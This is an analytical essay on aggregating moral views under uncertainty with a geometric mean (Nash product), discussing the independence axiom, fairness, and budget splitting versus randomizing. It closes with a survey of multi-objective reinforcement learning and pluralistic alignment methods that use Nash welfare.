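To follow this advice, the donor would choose one of her moral views at random, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and act on it for the rest of her life. She would satisfy independence from then on, and nobody could exploit her. If satisfaction is proportional to money, the geometric mean ranks this as highly as dividing every year's budget between the views. Yet few people would see it as a sensible response to moral doubt. If the draw picked the animal view, she would spend her life acting on a view she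 thinks is probably false.

### Putting fairness into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome agrees that Diamond's toss is better than an outright gift, but he keeps independence by describing the outcomes more fully. When the mother hands Abigail the treat without considering Benjamin, the outcome includes an unfairness to Benjamin that is absent when Abigail wins a fair toss. The results of the toss therefore differ from the outright gifts, and independence doesn't require the toss and the gifts to be equally good. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to drop independence or refine the outcomes so that they include chances.

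One reader of Garrabrant's post suggested a similar treatment of Alice and Bob, the couple choosing a city, by letting their joint utility depend on whether Bob receives the job offer. But the description of the outcome also has to include how likely the offer was. If no offer comes, they should move to Atlanta when the chance of California was 80% and to Boston when it was 5%.

Once the description of an outcome includes the lottery that produced it, independence becomes very easy to satisfy. If the donor's utility for any outcome is the geometric mean of the lottery that produced it, both possible results of her 60/40 device have a utility of 51.0, so the device's expected utility is also 51.0. The same method can make any rule satisfy independence, even one that ranks lotteries alphabetically by name. Independence then gives no guidance, because no pattern of choice can violate it. Many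 of the comparisons it requires would also become impossible to carry out, because nobody can offer the donor, for certain, the outcome in which humans get everything after a 60/40 draw.

Broome answers this worry by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out the alphabet, but it also requires deciding whether past chances are worth caring about before independence can count for or against any choice.

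The donor has trouble meeting the restriction. Whether she chose to give humans everything or left the choice to a device, the human view rates the outcome at 100 and the animal view rates it at 0. If she prefers one history to the other, she cares about something that has no value on any moral view she thinks might be correct. She also violates an assumption of Harsanyi's theorem, that the agent is indifferent whenever every view is. Redescribing the outcomes saves independence, but her preferences again conflict with a verdict the views share, this time that the two histories are equally good.

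### What could anyone owe a moral view?

Broome's theory of fairness is about claims, which are duties owed to particular people. He holds that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, and that a lottery can be a substitute when the good can't be divided. The geometric mean looks like this theory with credence as the strength of a claim, but in Broome's theory claims belong to people, and moral theories aren't people.

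Animals are a better candidate, because animals that the donor could have helped go without if she gives everything to humans. But her two views disagree about whether animals have a claim on her money. She should have given them all of it if the animal view is correct, and she owed them nothing if the human view is correct, so she doesn't owe them a 40% chance on either view.

She might think that humans and animals both have claims and that she should give each a fair chance. Then she has some credence in a third moral view, which she should include among the views she is combining. That credence doesn't justify a rule that treats the first two views themselves as claimants.

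Randomizing between moral views also has a drawback that Diamond's toss lacks. Exactly one child gets the treat however the mother chooses, but the donor can lower her chance of doing what the correct view ranks highest. That chance is 0.6 if she gives everything to humans, and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if she uses the 60/40 device. Psychologists call the same habit in guessing games probability matching, and they usually treat it as a mistake. Someone who knows that a light will be red 60% of the time, but can't predict when, should guess red every time.

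A defender of the geometric mean can reply that picking the option that is best on the correct view is not all that matters. The rule "my favourite theory" maximizes the chance of doing that, but it ignores how badly the chosen option does on every other view. This reply is fair, but it supports dividing the money, or choosing an option that does fairly well on both views, much more than it supports tossing a coin.

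Fairness is easier to justify when different people hold the views, as in a marriage or a legislature, because people can resent a decision or refuse to cooperate with it. But groups raise a different objection. Garrabrant asked critics of his couple example why Bob could have preferences if the couple could not. One reader replied that a group may have good reasons to use a rule that breaks the axioms, for instance because its members might lie or it lacks information. The reader considered such a rule an institution, not a preference, and thought it misleading to call it a new kind of rationality. The reader also argued that, by Harsanyi's theorem, only a utilitarian sum can represent what a group prefers.

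Garrabrant thinks that an individual can reasonably treat her different kinds of preference as he treats the couple. This makes the reader's objection relevant to the donor. If she resembles a committee, the geometric mean may be a good procedure for the committee without describing what she prefers. Otherwise, she can't justify breaking the axioms in the way a committee can. A procedure might still satisfy her, since she mainly needs a way to act, but people judge procedures by their results, and the geometric mean can leave every view worse off unless she applies it to whole plans.

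### A gamble or a compromise?

The main positive argument for requiring independence when combining moral views is that rational people already accept it when they are unsure about the facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who argue that because expected utility theory is the standard account of empirical uncertainty, maximizing expected choiceworthiness should be the standard account of moral uncertainty. They also quote the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who finds it "at least prima facie inelegant and undermotivated" to treat the two differently when nothing forces us to. The case of Heiyau and the insects adds some support, because if different rules apply to moral and factual doubts, her decision can depend on whether she classifies a doubt about sentience as moral or factual.

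Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the two kinds of uncertainty are not so alike. A gambler can measure every result in dollars, and an American football coach can measure every play in points, but moral theories may have no such common scale. An absolutist theory of duty divides acts into permitted and forbidden, whereas scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse, without forbidding any act. Many philosophers doubt that a single scale could cover both.

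This is a problem for the weighted sum, but it is only weak evidence against independence. An agent without exchange rates can still adopt a set of weights and keep it, and her choices will then satisfy independence. But she loses the usual reason for thinking those weights are right.

Their second reply, which bears more directly on the axiom, is that a theory of moral uncertainty should look for the best compromise between moral views rather than the best gamble on which of them is correct. They note that MacAskill himself has compared moral uncertainty with social choice and described the task in both as finding the best compromise.

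But expected utility theory also recommends compromises. In a well-known puzzle that Kaczmarek and colleagues retell, 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts that are about to flood, and a rescuer thinks each shaft equally likely. If she blocks the right shaft, all of them live, and if she blocks the wrong one, all of them die. If she blocks neither, ten die. She knows that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone, but she should block neither, because she then expects 10 deaths instead of 50. An agent who handles moral uncertainty in the same way will often choose an option that no view ranks first.

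The two approaches differ when the middle option is slightly worse than the average of the extremes. Suppose two equally credible views rate one option at 100 and 0, another at 0 and 100, and a compromise at 49 and 49. If a unit counts equally on both scales, the weighted sum ranks the compromise below either extreme. If the agent can toss a coin between the extremes, the geometric mean also ranks the compromise below the toss, which has an expected value of 50 on each view. The idea that moral uncertainty calls for compromise instead of gambling is therefore an awkward defence of a rule that violates independence by favouring gambles. That idea fits better with the ex post rule, or with Kaczmarek and colleagues' own variant, in which the agent takes the most likely option instead of randomizing.

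They also object that the analogy with empirical uncertainty conflicts with dividing a budget in proportion to credence. This objection will persuade only readers who already favor dividing the budget, and they concede that this intuition is far from universal. In a footnote they add that moral and factual uncertainty also differ because a person can be morally uncertain about how to handle factual uncertainty, but presumably not the other way round. They claim only that the case for the weighted sum is not "open and shut", not that these objections refute it.

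### Splitting the budget or flipping for it

The appeal of dividing a budget raises a problem for the geometric mean. If each view's value is linear in the money its cause receives, the rule scores a 60/40 split of the budget the same as a lottery that gives one cause a 60% chance of the whole budget and the other a 40% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people drawn to splitting would be just as happy with the lottery.

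An example that Epstein and Segal use for another purpose helps to explain why. Someone who likes a bottle of red wine and a steak equally should not care whether a lottery gives her a one-third chance of the wine and a two-thirds chance of the steak, or the reverse, since she will get only one of them. But she may care a great deal whether her dinner is a third of the bottle and two-thirds of the steak, or the reverse, because she consumes the two together.

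Independence applies to lotteries, and dividing a budget involves no chance, so a donor who prefers a divided budget to either extreme doesn't violate it. The ex post rule satisfies independence and still divides the budget in proportion to credence. The intuition that one should split a budget therefore doesn't support the part of the ex ante rule that violates independence. If anything, it counts against that part, because the ex ante rule treats splitting the budget as equivalent to flipping a coin between the extremes.

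Indifference leaves the donor free to split, so a defender might call it harmless, but any small advantage to flipping removes that freedom. Suppose sending money to two charities instead of one costs an extra dollar in fees. Dividing the remaining 99 dollars scores 50.5, and flipping for the full 100 scores 51.0. The rule then requires her to stake the whole budget on the flip to save one dollar.

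She could also deny that the values are linear. If each view's satisfaction rises with the square root of the money its cause receives, the 60/40 split scores 7.1 and the device 5.1, so the geometric mean ranks the split well above the device. But the weighted sum then also favors splitting, with about 69% going to humans if one unit counts equally on each scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that people who feel drawn to splitting either have such diminishing returns in mind or are mistaken about what they should do. On the first explanation, the geometric mean is not needed to make sense of splitting, though it can still determine how to split without exchange rates.

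Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider one defence of flipping. If 10,000 donors with the same credences each used the device, the law of large numbers would make the total almost the same as if they had all divided their money. About 6,000 would give to humans, and the proportion would rarely differ from 60% by more than a percentage point. Perhaps the total is what matters, in which case no donor does wrong by flipping. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this defence uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. They would first settle how a person should respond to moral uncertainty, and only then ask which procedures work well when many people follow them.

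Their underlying complaint is that the rule is cautious in the wrong way. It avoids options that have a low expected value on some view. But if an option might turn out extremely good or extremely bad on every view, the rule treats it the same as a safe option with the same expected values. The weighted sum also ignores this kind of risk, so the complaint is no reason to prefer the sum as a guide to safe choices. It does count against adopting the geometric mean in order to play safe morally.

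Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not consider independence in their final comparison of the geometric mean with the rescaled weighted sum. They find the two about equally good at ignoring options that nobody would choose. The geometric mean is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, which may or may not be a merit. They think the rescaled sum does better on attitudes to risk and on the problem of small worlds.

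In the 2019 draft, they tentatively favoured at least one version of the weighted sum, though they named fanaticism as the most plausible reason to resist it. By 2024 they were more neutral. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the published paper as finding the approach not obviously superior to the weighted sum, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

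## What happens when learning systems are trained on a Nash product?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step it observes its state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and its return is the total reward from one run, or episode. An agent that serves several goals or people receives a separate reward for each, and its designer has to decide how to combine the returns. Some researchers use the geometric mean, which they call Nash social welfare. Their objectives mostly stand for people or practical goals, with equal weights, but the mathematics is the same as for moral views.

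Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state s as

V(s) = the highest, over all actions a, of [r(s, a) + the expected value of V at the next state],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. The equation leaves out any reward the agent has already received. With one reward signal this does no harm, because past reward adds the same amount to every option. A weighted sum of several rewards works the same way. With a product, the agent has to maximize (past₁ + future₁) × (past₂ + future₂), and the past can change which future is best.

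### A two-step example

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that acts twice. The numbers below reproduce the paper's reported scores. The first step gives each of two objectives a reward of 1. In the second step the agent can go left for rewards of (8, 0), straight on for (3, 3), or right for (0, 8).

| Second step | Expected returns | Equal-weight average | Geometric mean of expected returns | Expected geometric mean |
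|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (9, 1) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Straight on | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin between left and right | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 3 |

No weighted sum favours going straight on. The geometric mean favours it if the agent combines the returns at the end of each episode, but favours the coin if the agent averages the returns over chance before combining them.

Now suppose the first step gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 1). The possible totals are (10, 0), (5, 3) and (2, 8), with products of 0, 15 and 16, so without a coin the agent should now go right. Its options in the second step are the same as before, so a value that depends only on the current state can't give the correct choice in both cases.

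### Two criteria

Scalarization means combining several returns into one number, and researchers distinguish two criteria by when this happens. The scalarized expected return (SER) averages each objective's return over episodes and then combines the averages. With a geometric mean, this is the ex ante rule. The expected scalarized return (ESR) combines the returns within each episode and then averages the results over episodes, which makes it the ex post rule. Kim and colleagues' version of ESR uses logarithms, so it is the expected-logarithm rule.

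The Bellman equation fails for a different reason under each criterion. Suppose chance decides whether the first reward is (2, 0) or (0, 2). Under ESR, an agent that remembers the first reward can go right if it was (2, 0) and left if it was (0, 2). One objective then ends with 8 and the other with 2, for a geometric mean of 4. An agent without memory does best by always going straight, which yields (5, 3) or (3, 5) and a geometric mean of about 3.9. The Bellman equation works again if the designer includes the rewards received so far in the state, but the agent then has far more states to learn about.

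Memory doesn't solve the problem under SER. Tossing a coin in the second step gives both objectives an expected return of 5, the best possible score. So does going right after (2, 0) and left after (0, 2), and so does the reverse, which gives one objective 10 and the other nothing in each episode. Whether the policy should go left after (2, 0) depends on what it would do after (0, 2), even though (0, 2) never occurs in that episode. The Bellman equation requires each branch to have its own value, which a rule that violates independence can't provide.

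An agent can still find the best policy under SER by optimizing the whole policy at once, using the frequencies at which it takes each action in each state. Each objective's expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so any local maximum of the sum of the logarithms is also a global maximum. A policy that randomizes can reproduce any attainable frequencies without using the history. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that for generalized Gini welfare, which gives more weight to worse-off objectives, some policy that uses the history beats every policy that doesn't. Since its definitions use expected returns, the comparison is presumably with policies that don't randomize.

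### Training on the ex post rule

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, chose the ex post rule because they did not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. In their example, one policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. Fan, Peng and colleagues prefer the second policy. This violates unanimity, since both users expect more from the first.

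This choice makes the best policy harder to compute. Fan and colleagues show that finding it is at least as hard as allocating indivisible items among people to maximize the product of their utilities. No efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best allocation unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. They note that an efficient method exists for the ex ante rule.

Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, is therefore an approximation. It keeps a table of the future reward that each objective can expect after each action in each state. At every step it adds these estimates to what each objective has already received and picks the action whose totals have the highest geometric mean. They offer a proof that the table converges, but not that the resulting policy is the best one. Even convergence seems doubtful near a tie, because the proof assumes that small changes in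 the estimates have small effects. If two actions have estimates of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), a tiny change in one estimate makes the algorithm switch between them.

Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-Learning in two small grid worlds, averaging over 50 runs. In the first, a taxi carries one passenger at a time between several pairs of places, and each pair is a separate objective. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest geometric mean of the methods they compared and the second-highest total. The weighted sum concentrated on the easiest routes, so it had the highest total but the lowest geometric mean, even after a search for the weights that gave the highest geometric mean. A simple policy that served one objective for 227 steps and then switched to the next did almost as well as Welfare Q-Learning.

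In the second world the agent gathers gold, gems and swords. The agent trained on the weighted sum largely neglected swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, that agent gathered swords and ignored gems. The agent trained on the geometric mean gathered about the same mixture under both sword rewards, as scale invariance predicts. The researchers added a small constant to every return to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, which slightly lowers every zero point.

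The algorithm learned more slowly as the number of objectives grew. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows theoretically that, for Nash welfare with n people and episodes of H steps, an agent's total shortfall while it learns grows at least in proportion to n(H/2)ⁿ. Some of that growth may only reflect the scale of Nash welfare, since a product of n returns can be as large as Hⁿ.

### Training on the ex ante rule

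In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the ex ante rule using only a fixed set of recorded episodes. They describe the problem as a version of Eisenberg and Gale's market that unfolds over time. Their algorithm learns a weight for each objective along with the policy, and at the best policy each weight equals 1 divided by that objective's expected return. These are the exchange rates an agent gets when it chooses a whole plan by the geometric mean with equal credences.

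As with the donor, the weights alone can leave several options tied. In the two-step example both weights are 1/5, so going left, going right and every mixture of the two have the same weighted sum. FairDICE breaks such ties by penalizing policies for departing from the recorded behaviour. With this penalty, the weighted sum and the Nash product have the same single best policy.

In one test the agent starts in a building with four rooms and can reach three goals, each a separate objective. The data came from 300 episodes of random movement. Jain's index, which measures equality in the results below, is 1 when all the returns are equal and 1/3 when one of the three objectives gets everything.

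| Policy | Total return | Jain's index | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.024 | 0.710 | −16.10 |
| Trained on the plain sum | 0.086 | 0.500 | −17.33 |
| Trained on the Nash product | 0.082 | 0.996 | −10.77 |

Training on the product gave up about 5% of the total and made the three returns almost equal.

The original paper also reported good results on simulated robots, but those no longer count as evidence. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026) found in *[Re] FairDICE* that a programming error had given every recorded action the same weight in these tests, so the agent was only imitating its data. The original researchers confirmed the mistake. Imitation produced sensible-looking behaviour, so nobody had noticed the error and the method appeared to work equally well at any penalty strength. After the correction, the method was very sensitive to penalty strength,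 with no clear pattern for choosing it, though it showed promise with as many as 100 objectives. The error did not affect the four-room test.

The AETDICE method, from 2026, can train on either ESR or SER. Kim and colleagues compared 100 episodes under each in a simulated taxi service with two groups of passengers. The taxi trained on ESR consistently served both groups. The taxi trained on SER served only one group in each episode, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, so the groups were served equally only on average.

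Kim and colleagues repeat earlier advice to use SER for a policy that will run many times and ESR for one that will run once. They also propose a compromise that applies part of the curvature within each episode and the rest after averaging. An adjustable setting moves the method gradually from ESR to SER. At intermediate settings, the taxi mixes balanced and specialized episodes. The compromise may be useful for a taxi service, but as a rule for combining moral views it could violate both unanimity and independence.

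### Learning from groups that disagree

Developers often train language models on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a statistical model estimates a reward that would explain their choices, and the developers train the language model to earn it. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study what to do when those people belong to groups with different values. Suppose half of them rate three answers at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half rate them at 0, ½ and 1. If the developers pool the comparisons, every answer wins half the time against every other, and the developers can't tell from the data that the middle answer is a compromise. Zhong and colleagues instead estimate a separate reward for each group and choose the policy with the highest geometric mean of the groups' expected rewards.

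Because the estimates may be wrong, the researchers score each policy by the lowest geometric mean consistent with the data. Under their assumptions, they prove an upper bound on the loss from imperfect estimates. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per group, so halving it takes about four times as much data. They assume that groups report honestly, but cite later work showing that a group can sometimes gain by misreporting.

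Their main results cover only policies that don't randomize, but the ex ante rule can still favour gambles, because a group's expected reward is an average over all the questions that users might ask. If two equally common questions had the three answers above, a policy could favour the first group on one question and the second group on the other, giving each group an expected reward of ½. If the compromise gave each group only 0.49, the alternating policy would have the higher geometric mean.

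The zero point is also a problem here. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant large enough to make every reward positive. They acknowledge that the choice of constant can change which policy wins. For example, suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of 1 and 0 before the constant is added, and another gives each group 0.4. With a constant of 0.1 the products are 0.11 and 0.25, so the equal policy wins, but with a constant of 1 they are 2 and 1.96, so the unequal policy wins. As the constant grows, the product ranks policies more and more like the plain sum.

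*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses the ex ante product in a simpler setting, where several agents repeatedly choose among the same options and learn how good each one is. The aim is to find the set of probabilities over options that maximizes the product of the agents' expected utilities.

### Agents with credences in moral theories

Some research on learning systems gives an agent credences in moral theories but combines the theories without using a Nash product. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents in grid worlds based on trolley problems. One of their methods, "Nash voting", is named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash product. Each theory gets the same budget of votes per episode to use for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total. Training treats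 the theories as competing players and aims for an equilibrium in which none could do better by changing only its own votes.

Unlike the Nash product, Nash voting doesn't tend to select compromises. A theory may put all its votes on an action it only slightly prefers, so an action that every theory ranks second can't win. Ecoffet and Lehman add that a theory with little at stake in an episode has no reason to save its votes.

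The second method, variance voting, is a weighted sum. Each theory's weight is its credence divided by how widely its ratings typically vary among the available actions. This variation is averaged over all the states the agent encounters, so each theory's weight stays fixed once training has settled. Fixed weights avoid the loss that can arise when an agent rescales the theories at every choice.

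Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, prove that if an agent's credences depend on the situation, a large class of rules, including the weighted sum, can violate unanimity. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. One theory, with credence 0.6, rates left at 1 and right at 0. The other, with credence 0.4, rates left at 4 and right at 3. Both theories rate left higher.

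But the robot has little computing power, so it gives rules more weight than predictions of consequences. Only the second theory's rating of the right-hand room comes from a rule. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the other three credences by 0.1 and rescale so that the credences for each room add up to 1. The credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 for the left-hand room but become about 0.13 and 0.87 for the right-hand room. The weighted sums are 2.2 for left and 2.61 for right, so the robot goes right.

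The geometric mean would have the same problem and would also lose its scale invariance. If the first theory's zero point is one unit lower, its satisfactions are 2 for left and 1 for right. The geometric means are then about 2.64 and 2.60, so the robot goes left. Multiplying the second theory's ratings by ten should make no difference, but because the two rooms now have different exponents, the scores become about 6.6 and 19.3 and the robot goes right.

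Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't consider it a fault. Their view is hard to accept if a credence is the probability that a theory is correct, since that probability can't depend on which room the robot enters. Limited computing power makes the robot's predictions less reliable, which is a reason to revise the ratings based on them. The violation disappears if the same set of credences is used for all actions.

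### Would a trained agent pay for another toss?

None of the experiments described here trains an agent on a Nash product of moral views weighted by credence. Nor do any of them offer an agent trained on a Nash product the trades that exploit a donor who chooses node by node, such as paying to toss a coin again. How such an agent would respond can therefore only be inferred from its design.

An agent trained on SER should refuse to pay for a second toss if the offer was part of its training. Training compares whole policies, as policy-level choice does, and a policy that pays has lower expected returns on both objectives. The taxi that keeps serving one group behaves this way. But if someone retrained the agent mid-episode, with a new product that excluded the outcomes chance had already ruled out, it could start paying.

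Welfare Q-Learning looks more vulnerable. Suppose a coin has just picked (0.9, 0.1) over (0.1, 0.9), the agent has not yet collected any reward, and another toss has a small cost. The algorithm's table averages each objective's reward over chance, so the algorithm rates another toss above the result and pays for it, as the node-by-node donor does. But Fan and colleagues designed the algorithm to maximize the expected geometric mean at the end of the episode, and paying for another toss only lowers that mean.
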